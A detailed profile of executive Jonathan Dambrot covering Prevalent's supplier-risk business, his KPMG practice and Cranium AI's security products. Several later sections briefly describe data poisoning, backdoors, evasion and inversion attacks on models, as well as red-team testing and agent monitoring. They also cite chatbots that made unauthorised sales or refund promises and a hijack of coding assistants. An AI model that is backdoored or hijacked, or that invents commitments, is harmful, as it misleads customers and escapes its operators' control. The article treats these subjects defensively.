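# Jonathan Dambrot's career: Prevalent, KPMG and Cranium AI

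## Prevalent and the business of checking suppliers, 2004–2019

Jonathan Dambrot is an American security executive and the chief executive of Cranium AI, which sells software to protect AI systems from attack. In 2004 he and Norman Menz founded Prevalent, a New Jersey company that came to specialise in checking the security of other companies' suppliers. (Prevalent AI, which Paul Stokes leads, is a different company.) Dambrot ran Prevalent until early 2019, then joined the accounting and consulting firm KPMG to lead its work on supplier security. He started Cranium there, and it became a separate company in 2023.

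### How a supplier check works

In security, a third party is an outside company, such as a supplier or software provider, that handles an organisation's data or can access its systems. A thief who breaks into one supplier may reach the data of all its customers. In May 2026 criminals attacked Instructure, whose Canvas software universities use to run courses. EdTech Magazine's *How Universities Can Manage Vendor Risk After the Canvas Breach* (2026) put the number of people affected at 275 million, across about 9,000 institutions.

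Third-party risk management, or vendor risk management, is the work of finding, judging and reducing the risks that third parties bring. Most of it consists of vendor assessments, each of which checks one supplier's security, usually through a standard questionnaire backed by evidence.

Suppose a law firm pays an outside company to store the documents for its lawsuits. The firm starts by listing all its suppliers and ranking them by the access they have. The document company ranks near the top because it holds clients' confidential files, while the company that waters the office plants ranks low. The firm then sends out a questionnaire. Many organisations use a standard one, and universities have written their own. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* asks suppliers about cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance. If the document company answers that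 it encrypts every stored file, the law firm can take its word, ask for proof, or send a consultant or an accountant to check. Prevalent's white paper *Legal Vendor Network* (2016) offers all of these as grades of assessment. If the answers are poor, the firm asks the supplier to fix the problems, accepts the risk or finds another supplier. It then watches outside signals about the supplier's security until the next assessment, which the trade calls continuous monitoring.

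### From compliance software to suppliers

Dambrot has said several times that he founded Prevalent while studying for an MBA through Penn State's online campus. Penn State World Campus' *iMBA Graduate Receives First Outstanding Alumnus Award* reports that he started the company halfway through the course, having already run a magic act and a chocolate company. The account comes from Dambrot himself, through his university and his own firm, but it is consistent with the dates, as he graduated in 2005 and Prevalent has given 2004 as its founding year.

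VCPost's *Prevalent Networks Raised $8 Million in Series B Funding* (2016) describes the early firm, Prevalent Networks, as an IT consulting company that worked on security, compliance and infrastructure. It did not specialise in suppliers. Around 2010 it was building add-ons for Control Compliance Suite, a program from the security company Symantec that helps a business follow its own rules and its regulators'. One add-on, the Policy Portal, let employees read company policies, accept or reject them and ask what they meant. In December 2010 the firm began to offer the Symantec suite as a managed service over the internet (Prevalent Networks, 2010). Dambrot and Menz both had the title of managing director.

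Prevalent turned to third-party risk in 2012, the year it later gave for its first product in the field (Prevalent, 2017). It is hard to tell whose idea this was. Dambrot speaks of the firm as his own project, while Prevalent's *Norman W. Menz III*, a company biography, credits Menz with a decision to concentrate on data that organisations lose through third parties. By early 2014 the firm had two products, Vendor Risk Manager for questionnaires and Vendor Threat Monitor for monitoring. It still had ties to its earlier business. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Prevalent Unveils Vendor Threat Monitor* (2014), the new Vendor Risk Manager connected directly to the Symantec suite, and the fashion house Donna Karan International, a client since 2006, gave an endorsement.

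### Synapse and the shared networks

A popular supplier may get much the same questions from every client, and each client chases, reads and files the answers on its own. In 2016 Prevalent released Synapse, a platform intended to avoid this duplication. It combined the questionnaire and monitoring software and added a "vault" of completed assessments that many clients could use.

Clients sharing a file on a supplier may face different risks from it. For example, a printer may produce brochures for one client and patients' letters for another. Fierce Sensors' *Prevalent Launches Prevalent Synapse* describes a component for this called Services Framing, in which each client specified how much risk a given kind of business relationship carried. The software then used the shared evidence to calculate a separate score for each client.

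Law firms were the first to pool their checks this way. A committee from 25 large firms began planning with Prevalent in mid-2015, and the Legal Vendor Network opened in January 2016. A member looked up a supplier in a database of more than 125,000 entities and asked Prevalent to load the evidence on it. Prevalent collected the evidence for members, so that two firms would not question the same supplier at the same time, and put it in the repository for any member that asked. Each firm then judged the risk itself.

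Suppose, for illustration, that 50 firms each use the same 100 suppliers. If each firm assesses them separately, the firms carry out 50 × 100 = 5,000 assessments. Pooling the assessments would cut that number by 98%, to 100.

Actual savings were much smaller. Supplier lists overlap only in part. Keller (2018), in *Over 40% of the top 100 law firms are members*, a post on Prevalent's blog, wrote that members were finding 30% to 50% of their vendors already there. Each firm also still has to read the evidence and decide what to do about it. In Prevalent's *Global Medium Enterprise Legal Company Case Study*, one law firm cut its effort from more than eight hours per vendor to four or five, and its wait from over 20 days to between six and ten. These numbers come from a single anonymous customer, which answered a survey for Prevalent's *Medium Enterprise Legal Company* in June 2020. A saving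 of less than half is at least plausible for a service that shares only the collection of evidence.

Prevalent next turned to universities. In June 2016 it launched a Higher Education Vendor Network with Ohio State and Penn State, Dambrot's own university, whose online arm he also advised (Prevalent, 2016). Suppliers would prepare one set of evidence and share it with all their current and potential university customers. Universities were also working on the problem themselves, and that October they published the first version of their common questionnaire (Internet2, 2017). Internet2, a technology consortium for higher education, now offers its members a supplier-risk service, announced in April 2026, that runs on software from another company, UpGuard (Lewis, 2026).

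### What a supplier's answers are worth

A pool of questionnaires is only as useful as the answers in it. In *Checkbox TPRM is Dead. Start Engineering Risk*, Dovzhik (2026) called the questionnaire routine in third-party risk management (TPRM) "a waste of time". He argues that a company that sends each supplier 500 questions produces paperwork for regulators but learns little about whether the supplier's failure would bring the company down. He thinks it would do better to trace how the supplier's systems connect to its own and run the five tests that matter. Dovzhik is the chief executive of Lema.ai, which sells a competing product, and he offers no data.

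He was not the only person to make this complaint. In 2013 John Yeo, European director of the security company Trustwave, made a similar one in Computer Weekly's *Bad outsourcing decisions cause 63% of data breaches*. Yeo said that clients seldom validated what suppliers told them, and that good questions were worthless unless someone then gathered real evidence. Prevalent's method could include such evidence, as well as visits, so "checkbox" is unfair to the thorough version of it. But the law firms' options also included a plain self-assessment with no review of evidence, and the criticism is fair for that version.

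A questionnaire completed in March can't cover a breach in July. Vendor Threat Monitor was meant to address this by sending clients automatic alerts about a supplier's data, operational, financial and brand risks between assessments. The alerts help when answers have gone out of date, but they help less when answers were untrue from the start, because much of what a questionnaire asks about, such as who inside the supplier can open which files, leaves few traces visible to outsiders.

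Neither questionnaires nor monitoring worked well for small suppliers. In June 2017 Prevalent bought Datum Security, whose software collected security evidence from small and medium-sized businesses. In the announcement, carried by Vigilance Security Magazine, Prevalent (2017) conceded that a standard questionnaire may have little relevance to a company of 25 people, and that too little data exists on such companies for monitoring to be of much use. Prevalent had a reason to point out these problems, because it had just bought a product meant to solve them. Still, the gap was large, since by the announcement's count more than 80% of the roughly six million American companies with employees have fewer than 20 of them.

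### Growth, and the 63% figure

Prevalent raised outside money in three rounds. The investment firm Fulcrum Equity Partners put in $4 million in 2014. The deal left Dambrot and Menz in charge of strategy and daily operations, according to VARinsights' *Prevalent Secures Growth Equity Investment From Fulcrum Equity Partners* (2014). In January 2016 Fulcrum and Spring Mountain Capital invested another $8 million in a Series B, mostly for sales and marketing, according to Private Equity Wire's *Fulcrum Equity Partners and Spring Mountain Capital invest USD8m in Series B*. On 17 November 2016, Prevalent (2016) announced a $60 million Series C led by the private equity and venture capital firm Insight Venture Partners.

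Dambrot said in a release from Prevalent (2017) that the company had more than tripled in size during 2016. He did not say whether he meant revenue, customers or staff. Prevalent was still a small firm, and the fast-growth award it won that February was in the category for companies with 50 to 100 employees.

According to the Series C announcement, Synapse was also monitoring and managing more than 200,000 vendors. Fourteen months later, Keller counted over 250,000 vendors under continuous monitoring and "hundreds" with an assessment. An undated Prevalent page puts the number assessed in the thousands. Either way, very few of these vendors had filled in a questionnaire, and the software watched the rest only from outside.

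Ratings from Gartner, a research firm that evaluates business software, gave Prevalent some standing with buyers. Gartner sorts vendors into four groups by completeness of vision and ability to execute, and "Visionaries" are those that score better on vision than on execution. In May 2016, Prevalent reported that it was the only Visionary in vendor risk management for the second time in a row (Prevalent, 2016). A year later it had risen to "Leader", the top group (Prevalent, 2017). It must have dropped back to Visionary after that, because in 2020 it announced another move from Visionary to Leader (Prevalent, 2020). Gartner warns that its ratings are opinions, not statements of fact.

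In its Series C announcement, Prevalent said that up to 63% of all data breaches were due to third parties, but named no source. The same figure had appeared that spring in *Third Party Access Is A Major Source Of Data Breaches* (2016), a report by Soha Systems, which sold software for supplier access. Soha gave the figure as background, also without a source. Its own survey asked 219 managers and executives about their priorities, so it could not measure the causes of breaches. IAPP's *Surprising stats on third party vendor risk and breach likelihood* nevertheless presented the 63% as a survey finding.

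The most likely origin is Trustwave's *2013 Global Security Report*. Trustwave investigated more than 450 breaches in 2012 and found that in 63% of them, an outside firm responsible for IT support, development or maintenance had introduced the weakness the attackers used. (In its summary of key findings, Trustwave used the same 63% for a weaker claim, that these victims had outsourced a major part of their IT support.) The sample was skewed towards retailers (45% of cases) and food and drink businesses (24%), and the typical victim was a small shop or franchise that paid someone else to run its systems. The Computer Weekly headline had already left out these limits.

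Prevalent's figure may have come from Trustwave's, but that is a guess based on the matching number and subject, since no document links the two. If the guess is right, a finding about one company's caseload in 2012 was being presented as a fact about all breaches by 2016. Other counts were much lower. The website DataBreaches.net and the company Protenus examined the breaches that American health organisations had reported to the government in 2016 and found that 30% involved third parties (*Third party breaches in the healthcare sector are nothing to sneeze at*, 2016).

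### Did Dambrot sell Prevalent?

In Infinum's podcast *Navigating AI security and governance in 2024 with Jonathan Dambrot*, Dambrot said of Prevalent, "I sold that to a private equity firm." In Penn State's *World Campus alumnus receives award for support of students, outreach*, he says his first chance to give money to the university came "when I sold that business." According to KPMG's staff biography, *Jonathan Dambrot*, he sold the company to Insight at the end of 2016 and left in January 2019.

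At the time, Prevalent announced the deal as a funding round rather than a sale of the company, and said the new capital would pay for expansion and product development. Prevalent's law firm, Fenwick, called the deal a $60 million Series C financing, and Perlman (2016), in *Risk Management Co. Prevalent Raises $60M In Funding*, reported it the same way.

Eleven days after the announcement, Spring Mountain Capital (2016) disclosed that it had sold its stake in Prevalent to Insight, less than ten months after buying it. Insight had therefore bought out at least one existing shareholder as well as putting new money into the business. Prevalent's *Our Investors*, a web page from after the deal, still lists Fulcrum beside Insight, so Insight did not buy out every shareholder. Spring Mountain also said it was confident that Dambrot and Menz would go on building the company, and Dambrot stayed on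 as chief executive for two more years.

These documents do not show what share of the company Insight held after the deal, or whether Dambrot and Menz sold any of their own stock. "Sold" is ordinary shorthand if Insight ended up with a majority, since a deal that transfers control can still be announced as a growth round, but the word overstates the 2016 deal if Insight took a minority. Dambrot's remark to Penn State suggests that he did sell shares, though he gave no date. The safe description is that Insight led a $60 million investment in Prevalent and bought out an earlier investor, and that Dambrot and KPMG have since called this a sale.

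On 19 February 2019 Prevalent (2019) named Kevin Hickey to replace Dambrot as chief executive and said that Dambrot would remain on the board. Hickey came from the security company BeyondTrust and brought three of its executives with him. He was still in charge on 2 October 2024, when Mitratech (2024), a Texas company that makes compliance software, announced that it had acquired Prevalent from Insight Partners, as the investor was by then called. Insight evidently had control by that date, but this does not show when it gained control. Hickey (2024), in *Prevalent Acquired by Mitratech*, cited Prevalent's own annual study as one reason for the deal. The study found that 61% of companies had suffered a third-party security incident in the past year, three times the level of 2021.

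Neither company mentioned Dambrot having any part in that sale. By his account, he had been wondering what to do after Prevalent when KPMG asked whether he wanted to run its third-party practice, and he agreed on the condition that he could do the work differently.

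## KPMG and the making of Cranium, 2019–2023

People usually work at a Big Four accounting firm such as KPMG before starting a company. "I kind of did it backwards," Dambrot told the podcast host Brett in *AI Security*, an interview given after Cranium's launch. He said no when KPMG first approached him because he had raised some money to go into another business. He changed his mind after meeting several partners, including Kyle Kappel of the cyber security practice. He was impressed by the firm's 1,000 data scientists in the United States, and he wanted to run something larger than Prevalent.

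He gave this account when KPMG owned part of his company, so he had reason to speak well of the firm. The month he started is uncertain, but he told Brett he had been a partner for about three and a half years before Cranium separated from KPMG in March 2023, which suggests he started in autumn 2019.

### Partner or principal, US or global

KPMG's staff page listed Dambrot as Principal, Cyber Security Services, and US leader for third-party security. He developed the firm's strategy and tools in that field and advised clients. In interviews he describes himself as a partner who led the practice globally.

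Partner and principal are much the same rank. In an American accounting firm, a partner is usually an owner who is a certified public accountant (CPA), and a principal is usually an owner without that licence. Firms can have many principals. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA council votes* (1997) describes a rule change that required only a simple majority of a firm's owners to be CPAs. Dambrot's biographies mention an MBA and two security qualifications but no accounting licence, so "principal" is the expected title. People at KPMG also use the words loosely. The Conference Board's *Anu Puvvada*, a biography of another KPMG executive, calls her a principal in one line and a partner in the next. KPMG's announcement of Cranium, *Innovation leader in delivering trust and security to AI models* (2023), calls Dambrot a "former KPMG partner".

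There is less evidence that Dambrot's role was global. KPMG is a network of legally separate national firms, and he worked for the American one, KPMG LLP. He may well have coordinated work across several of these firms, but the wider title comes from his interviews and from a Shared Assessments biography written after he had left. The page KPMG published during his time there covers only the US role.

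### Shared Assessments

Dambrot also had a position in Shared Assessments, the main membership body for people who manage vendor risk, which produces standard questionnaires and a professional certification. In April 2019 he was one of ten people it honoured at its annual summit, receiving the Cornerstone Award for lasting contributions. According to The Santa Fe Group's *2019 Shared Assessments Summit Awards Presented to Leaders in Third Party Risk* (2019), he had chaired the steering committee and had recently joined the advisory board. The Santa Fe Group, which manages the programme, listed him under Prevalent rather than KPMG, so the award was for earlier work.

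A biography that Shared Assessments published during his KPMG years credits him with developing the "body of knowledge" for the Certified Third Party Risk Professional certification, meaning the material that holders should know, and with supporting a maturity model that companies can use to grade their own vendor-risk programmes. These were group efforts, and it is unclear how much he wrote himself. The award announcement also thanks Ken Peterson, another of the ten, and his team for hours of work on the certification's curriculum.

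### Sixteen models and 50,000 assessments a day

At KPMG, Dambrot set out to automate much of the routine work that Shared Assessments had helped to standardise. His practice used machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples. He told Infinum that the practice built 16 models for third-party work, but did not explain what each one did. Shared Assessments' *Mitushi Pitti*, the biography of a KPMG managing director, also mentions automation and machine learning models in third-party security programmes, which supports his general claim but does not confirm the number.

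His best example is a client that had tens of thousands of vendors but could manage only about 500 manual assessments a year. With the models, he said, the practice could do 50,000 a day. If the client had 20,000 vendors, assessing each of them once would take about 40 years manually and just under ten hours with the models.

The manual figure in this comparison is easy to believe. A client in that position checks 2.5% of its suppliers in a year without knowing whether it has picked the right ones. The figure for the models is harder to judge because Dambrot gave no accuracy figures and did not say what a model's assessment consisted of. A manual assessment depends on the supplier's answers, which a model cannot speed up. The 50,000 a day therefore probably refers to scoring information that KPMG already held or could collect automatically, which would be closer to continuous monitoring than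 to a full assessment. It is also probably a measure of capacity, since at that rate the models could well have covered the client's entire list within a day.

If the models wrongly passed 1% of 20,000 suppliers, 200 risky companies would go through unreviewed. It would be safer to use the models to sort the list and have people assess the doubtful cases. If the models flagged 5%, the 1,000 manual assessments would take two years at the client's old pace, compared with 40 years for the full list. That is a much smaller gain than the one Dambrot described, and he did not say whether KPMG used the models this way.

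### Where the idea came from

To make these assessments, KPMG, itself a third party to its clients, was putting sensitive data from very large companies through its models, and people relied on the output to make decisions about their supply chains. Dambrot says he asked when they would discuss securing all this and got the reply "what do you mean?"

Over perhaps two years, he asked about 100 chief information security officers at other companies how they could see what AI and machine learning systems their organisations were running. He told Brett that he could not get a positive answer. These were conversations rather than a survey, and he was looking for a business to build, but the result is plausible for the years before ChatGPT, when data scientists often ran their own projects and few security teams had a reason to ask about them.

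KPMG gave a slightly different account. In the launch announcement, Cliff Justice, its head of enterprise innovation, said that "our KPMG Studio team identified a real market need for Cranium". KPMG Studio was the firm's incubator for new businesses. Dambrot and KPMG each credited themselves with the main role, but the two accounts are compatible if Dambrot brought the idea and the Studio tested the demand for it.

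The field he had in mind is now called AI security. Accounting Today's *KPMG spins out new AI security company* drew the useful distinction that many companies used AI in security, while Cranium worked on the security of the AI itself. Dambrot and the technology news site SiliconANGLE, in its report on the launch, named several kinds of attack. The main ones are easiest to follow with a model that scores suppliers:

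- Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from, so that it learns, say, to rate a certain kind of risky supplier as safe.
- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, which then works normally until it meets a particular signal.
- Model evasion means crafting an input so that a sound model misjudges it, as when a supplier shapes its answers to get a good score.
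- Model inversion means using a model's outputs to work out private information about the data it learned from, such as one client's confidential records.

Dambrot did not tell either interviewer of any such attack on KPMG's models. He told Infinum about a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for a dollar, and an Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy the airline then had to honour. He used them as examples of companies trusting AI too much. Neither incident required a poisoned model, so they are weak evidence of how common the four attacks were.

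### From pitch to separate company

Dambrot wrote his business plan and pitch deck over a weekend and has called the deck probably the worst anyone has ever seen. He says KPMG still gave him his first $3 million, on the understanding that the business would eventually leave the firm. He told Brett that he worked on the project for a couple of years before it left, so he probably pitched it in 2021.

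KPMG also formed the Studio that year. Dambrot had not heard of it when he made his pitch, and his project was the first to go through it. The Studio's leader, Anu Puvvada, said in InnovationMap's *How this Houston-based studio is tackling billion-dollar problems with internal innovation* that she wanted ideas that addressed a problem worth more than $1 billion. KPMG says staff first test and shape an idea, then develop the product and find early users, and finally prepare the business to "spin in" or "spin out". KPMG keeps a spin-in and licenses it to clients, but sells a spin-out or makes it a separate company.

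Cranium's team then needed design partners, clients that help shape a product before it goes on general sale. Dambrot went to companies he was already advising, which he describes as the largest in financial services, life sciences and consumer goods. The team worked through who might attack these companies' AI systems and how, but soon found that many of the companies were not ready for this analysis. Some did not know which divisions used machine learning, and it was often unclear who should be responsible for it. The team therefore made an inventory of a company's AI the basis of the product and added protection against attacks.

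The design agency Infinum ran workshops and did design work for the product. It also hosts the podcast on which Dambrot has told much of this story, so its interviewer had little reason to press him on the details.

The team had been designing for machine learning systems, but the plan changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the same clients want to use generative AI models that write text or code. Dambrot told Infinum that many of the features first discussed "weren't really the things that ultimately clients really needed". He told Brett that he would not have made some of the early decisions if he had known how fast the technology would change. But the change also solved his hardest sales problem, getting people to talk to him about AI security. Few had wanted to two years earlier, and now they were coming to him.

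KPMG's dealmakers helped prepare the business for outside investors. Andrew Matuszak, who runs KPMG Ventures, the firm's venture capital arm, said in InnoLead's *Q&A* (2024) that much of this work is setting realistic expectations. He said founders tend to overestimate how much they will raise and how many trial users will become paying customers. Dambrot's previous fundraising experience helped.

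SYN Ventures, which invests in cybersecurity companies, led a $7 million seed round, and KPMG took part. It is unclear how Dambrot's first $3 million fits in. Cranium raised a further $25 million that October, and its *Investment Led by Telstra Ventures with Participation from KPMG LLP* (2023) put the company's total funding at $32 million, which leaves $7 million for everything before. Either the $3 million was part of the seed round, or KPMG treated it as its own development spending and it was left out of the total.

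Cranium separated from KPMG in March 2023, and KPMG announced it on 5 April as the Studio's first spin-out. KPMG and SYN both took minority stakes, but the announcement did not give percentages. Two minority stakes can add up to a majority, so Dambrot and his colleagues did not necessarily hold control.

### When it began, and who founded it

Directories and news reports give different years for Cranium's founding. The Org, a website that collects company staff lists, lists Dambrot as becoming a KPMG Studio "Pioneer", the Studio's name for its innovators, in 2021. SiliconANGLE's *Cranium secures $25M in funding to enhance AI security and trust* (2023) gives 2022 as the founding year. TrueUp's *Cranium* gives 18 May 2022 but cites no document, and Craft's *Cranium* gives 2023. Work inside KPMG began around 2021 and the company became independent in 2023, which explains those two dates. The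 2022 date may mark a legal registration or a formal start within the Studio, but this is a guess.

Sources also differ on whether Dambrot is Cranium's founder or a co-founder. KPMG's announcement called him "Founder & CEO", and Puvvada called him "the founder". He introduced himself to Infinum as a co-founder, which is the better description, since Craft lists Dambrot, Felix Knoll, Daniel Christman and Paul Spicer as founders.

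At least two of the others came from KPMG. Knoll, who became chief operating officer and chief revenue officer, had led sales and marketing strategy at the Studio, according to Mayer Brown's *Felix Knoll*. Christman had been a senior associate in cyber strategy, and The Org's *Daniel Christman* credits him with leading the development of KPMG's AI Security Framework, the method its consultants used with clients. If that is right, some of the thinking behind Cranium came from a fairly junior colleague whom the usual account leaves out. Spicer became vice-president of product.

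### An adviser that owns part of a vendor

Because Dambrot was advising the clients, Cranium's team already had the meetings at large banks that a new software company usually struggles to get. Puvvada listed other advantages that an independent start-up lacks, including a technology team, KPMG's marketing and the use of its name. The software also had to meet KPMG's standards for development and security, which must have reassured cautious buyers.

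The same help makes early demand for Cranium harder to judge. Companies that agreed to try it were dealing with a KPMG partner they already knew, so their interest is weaker evidence for the product than a stranger's would be. SYN's investment is better evidence because SYN was an outside investor risking its own money.

KPMG's stake in Cranium also creates a conflict of interest. A bank that hires KPMG to advise it on securing its AI might ask which product to buy. If the bank chooses Cranium, KPMG's stake may become more valuable. KPMG's recommendation could be honest, and Cranium could be the best choice, but the bank can't tell from the recommendation alone.

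KPMG intended to sell its advice and Cranium's software together. In the launch announcement, Kappel, one of the partners who had drawn Dambrot to the firm, promoted KPMG's framework "combined with the Cranium platform". KPMG's Irish firm later joined Cranium and Microsoft in a service that helps companies prepare for the EU AI Act, using Cranium's software to check their systems against the law. The conflict is weaker there because the Irish firm, though it shares the KPMG name, is legally separate from the American firm that invested in Cranium.

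Accountants have general rules for such situations. The professional code of the American Institute of CPAs, AICPA (2026), has sections on objectivity, independence, and commissions and referral fees. States can extend such duties to owners who are not CPAs, as Ohio does in Ohio Administrative Code's *Application of ethics rules to non-CPA owners*. But a client would still need to know how KPMG applied these general rules to Cranium.

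Dambrot told Infinum that the spin-out took a lot of negotiation, because KPMG is highly regulated and the two sides had to "put the proper guardrails in place". He did not say what the guardrails were, and no published account of them seems to exist, so it is unclear whether KPMG's consultants must mention the stake when they recommend Cranium, or must compare it with rival products. Matuszak came closest to the subject when he warned companies against favouring what they had built themselves and said that a venture arm should feel free to back competitors, but he was talking about how a firm invests, not what it tells its clients. The only public safeguard is that KPMG disclosed its stake in the launch announcement, which helps only those clients who have read it.

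## Cranium as an independent company, 2023–2026

On 26 October 2023, about seven months after it left KPMG, Cranium announced a $25 million Series A round led by Telstra Ventures, the venture capital arm of Australia's largest telecommunications company. KPMG and SYN Ventures invested again, and Cranium (2023) put its total funding at $32 million. Dambrot told Brett that Telstra Ventures had "preempted" the round by making an offer before Cranium sought one. He thought it helped that Cranium worked in both AI and cybersecurity, where investors were still spending freely. HiddenLayer, a competitor whose founder Dambrot counts as a friend, also raised a $50 million round, according to news linked in Kovacs's *AI Security Firm Cranium Raises $25 Million*.

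It is unclear whether Cranium has raised money since. StartupIntros' *Series A funding round for Cranium raising $7M in January 2025* gives a new total of $46 million, although adding $7 million to the previous $32 million makes $39 million. VCBacked, another funding directory, dates the latest funding to February 2025 but gives a total of only $7.3 million, less than a third of the 2023 round. A round of about $7 million in early 2025 would explain part of both entries, but Cranium does not seem to have announced one.

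### How a bank would check a chatbot

Cranium's software finds an organisation's AI systems and lists their parts. It also tests the systems, helps to fix them, checks them against laws and standards, and shares the results. A bank's systems, for example, might include a customer-service chatbot bought from a small supplier that built it on a language model rented from a large AI laboratory.

The bank first has to find the AI it is running. Detect AI, which Cranium launched on 22 October 2024, scans a company's code for AI libraries, models and datasets. Cranium (2024) promised a list of all AI systems within hours instead of days or weeks. A scan of the bank's code could show that its website calls the supplier's chatbot, but not what happens after the call, because that code belongs to the supplier. The supplier would have to scan it, using a similar tool called CodeSensor. Cranium's *How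 a leading Global Financial Services organization exposed critical AI vulnerabilities*, an undated case study of an unnamed customer, quotes a user who set up the tool in 30 minutes without help.

The scan produces an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models, data, software and services that make up an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which security teams use to list a program's components. The chatbot's inventory might list the rented model, the old customer emails the supplier used to adapt it, open-source libraries and a cloud service. If researchers later found a flaw in an open-source library, the bank could quickly check whether the chatbot used it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) gives such rapid response as one reason to keep these inventories.

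The bank would still have to trust that the list was complete. CodeSensor uses language models to read code, according to Carahsoft's *Cranium Solutions for the Public Sector*, so it can miss or mislabel things. The laboratory's training data would not appear in the supplier's code, and the supplier may know no more about it than the bank does. The law firm Foley & Lardner warns in *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026) that standards for these inventories are still at an early stage, and advises buyers to require an alternative, such as an outside security review, when a supplier can't disclose the details.

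The next step is testing, in a part of the platform called Arena. Archer's *Adopt and accelerate AI safety*, a partner's product page, explains that Cranium builds a simulation from the bill of materials and attacks the simulation. The bank can therefore test without disturbing its customers, but the simulation is only as accurate as the bill of materials. If the supplier left out a filter or a hidden instruction, the real chatbot might behave quite differently.

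Suppose the testers ask for another customer's balance in 1,000 different ways and the chatbot refuses every time. By a standard statistical rule, the true success rate for such attempts could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker making 10,000 automated attempts would succeed about 30 times. The results also wouldn't apply to kinds of attack the testers hadn't tried.

Cranium added Arena Shield in October 2025. If the tests find a weakness, a team can use Arena Shield to apply guardrails, repeat the attack and export the settings that worked. The bank might, for example, add a filter that blocks account numbers. If the weakness lay deeper in the chatbot, only the supplier or the laboratory could repair it.

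The platform then checks the system against the EU AI Act, ISO standards and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. The result goes into an AI Card, a summary of the system's security and compliance that the supplier can share with clients, regulators and buyers. SiliconANGLE's *Cranium launches AI Card to streamline compliance and trustworthiness* (2023) reported that the card could fill in some compliance information automatically from data already in the platform. The suppliers in the case study, however, "self-attested" to a set of NIST requirements to generate their cards. Cranium calls the card a "digital passport", but part of it may rest on the supplier's own word, whereas a government checks a person's identity before issuing a passport.

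### What carries over from supplier checks

Dambrot told Brett that Cranium built its tools for companies' own AI and then used them to examine suppliers. Much of the older method for assessing suppliers still applies. A bank can list AI systems as it lists suppliers, start with those that handle the most sensitive data and ask for the same evidence on each. A supplier can prepare one AI Card for all its customers, much as suppliers shared completed questionnaires through Prevalent's networks.

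The evidence goes out of date faster, though. KPMG's *Balancing ROI and Risk* (2023) compares ordinary software to a football, which a manufacturer makes by fixed steps, and an AI model to an athlete, who keeps learning and needs watching. The comparison exaggerates how much models learn in use, since many stay fixed until someone updates them. But the chatbot's supplier could switch to a newer version of the rented model overnight, and the bank might see no sign of the change. The bank could ask the same test questions every week and compare the answers, which would catch large changes more reliably than small ones.

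In July 2025 Cranium and Supply Wisdom (2025) announced Know Your AI, a product for this problem. Supply Wisdom monitors suppliers for financial, operational and other risks, and the joint product was to add repeated security tests of the suppliers' AI. The companies planned to offer it from the last quarter of 2025.

Standard evidence also proves less about a chatbot than about a safeguard such as encryption. A bank can check that a supplier encrypts every stored file, but it can't check the chatbot's answer to every question a customer might ask. Two suppliers may rent the same model and get different results because they gave it different instructions and data. KPMG's *The leadership guide to securing AI* (2023) also reports that it was not uncommon for suppliers to add AI without disclosing which models they used or how they secured them. An AI Card makes a supplier's disclosures easier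 to share, but the supplier still has to agree to make them.

### From models to agents

Cranium's early products dealt mainly with models and the data and software around them. In May 2024 it added AI Exposure Management, which uses a language model and information about current threats to work out how someone might attack a given system (SiliconANGLE, *Cranium launches exposure management solution to safeguard AI systems*, 2024). It added Detect AI that autumn. By October 2025 the company was building products for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with some independence.

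If the bank's supplier turns its chatbot into an agent that can refund fees and change customers' addresses, an attacker who fools it may get money rather than just a wrong or indiscreet answer. The inventory therefore has to show what the agent can do as well as what it is made of. Help Net Security's *New Cranium AI features enhance compliance, security, and agentic AI scalability* describes AgentSensor, a tool for this that detects agents, the tools they use and the other agents they interact with.

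Testing everything in advance also becomes impractical. An agent with ten tools can use them in 10⁵ = 100,000 different sequences in five steps, not counting the different things it can do with each tool. A company therefore also needs to monitor agents while they work and stop them when they go wrong.

In May 2026 Cranium bought Aiceberg, a company that sells security and risk management for AI agents. Cranium said the combined platform would include tools to monitor and control agents and keep them within set limits. Aiceberg's chief executive, Alex Schlager, became Cranium's chief technology officer and took charge of merging the two companies' software. All of Aiceberg's staff joined Cranium, and Dambrot remained chief executive. The announcement did not include a price. It described the combined platform as the "largest, independent" one of its kind, but contained no customer or revenue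 figures to support "largest". "Independent" probably means only that no bigger technology company owns Cranium, since KPMG invested in both of its announced funding rounds.

Cranium has also published research on how agents fail. It reported a way to hijack AI coding assistants, which write and run code for programmers, and make them keep running an attacker's code. The company said others in the security industry had confirmed this class of attack. The research shows that Cranium's staff can find serious weaknesses in agents, but not how well its product protects customers from them.

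Customers still need people to act on what the software finds. In a 2026 alliance, Cranium and ISTARI, a firm that advises on resilience to cyberattacks, offer AI security and governance as a managed service, in which outside specialists do some of that work. To reduce that work, Cranium also has a partnership with Weights & Biases that builds security checks into the tools developers use to make AI systems.

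### The practitioner guides

Dambrot and his three co-founders contributed to two guides published in 2023. The Global Resilience Federation, through which companies share information about security threats, brought together people from more than 20 organisations, including Wells Fargo, Johnson & Johnson, Microsoft, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the research organisation MITRE. It asked KPMG to run the discussions and write up the results. KPMG's guide for practitioners covers five subjects, including the AI bill of materials. The guide for executives came out of interviews and working sessions that KPMG and Cranium led.

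The practitioners' guide advises companies to require a bill of materials from suppliers. The executives' guide recommends that companies make openness about AI a condition of doing business, write it into new and existing contracts, and have suppliers explain how they validate their systems. Cranium sells software for much of this. When Brett asked Dambrot how he was getting people to associate AI security with Cranium, he gave the guides as his first example.

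The advice is still worth considering, because two organizations outside the project, neither of which sells Cranium's product, have reached similar conclusions. Foley & Lardner gives manufacturers much the same advice about contracts, and the Institute for Security and Technology argues for AI bills of materials on grounds of national security and risk management.

### Dambrot's public positions

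Dambrot has argued since 2023 that AI used by suppliers is a third-party risk. That June he told SiliconANGLE that ChatGPT had made organisations realise they did not know where their vendors were using AI. In the interview with Brett, from about October 2023, he added that companies without their own data scientists depend on outside AI services. In July 2025 he said that a company is "exposed" if it does not know where its suppliers' models come from or how they are behaving.

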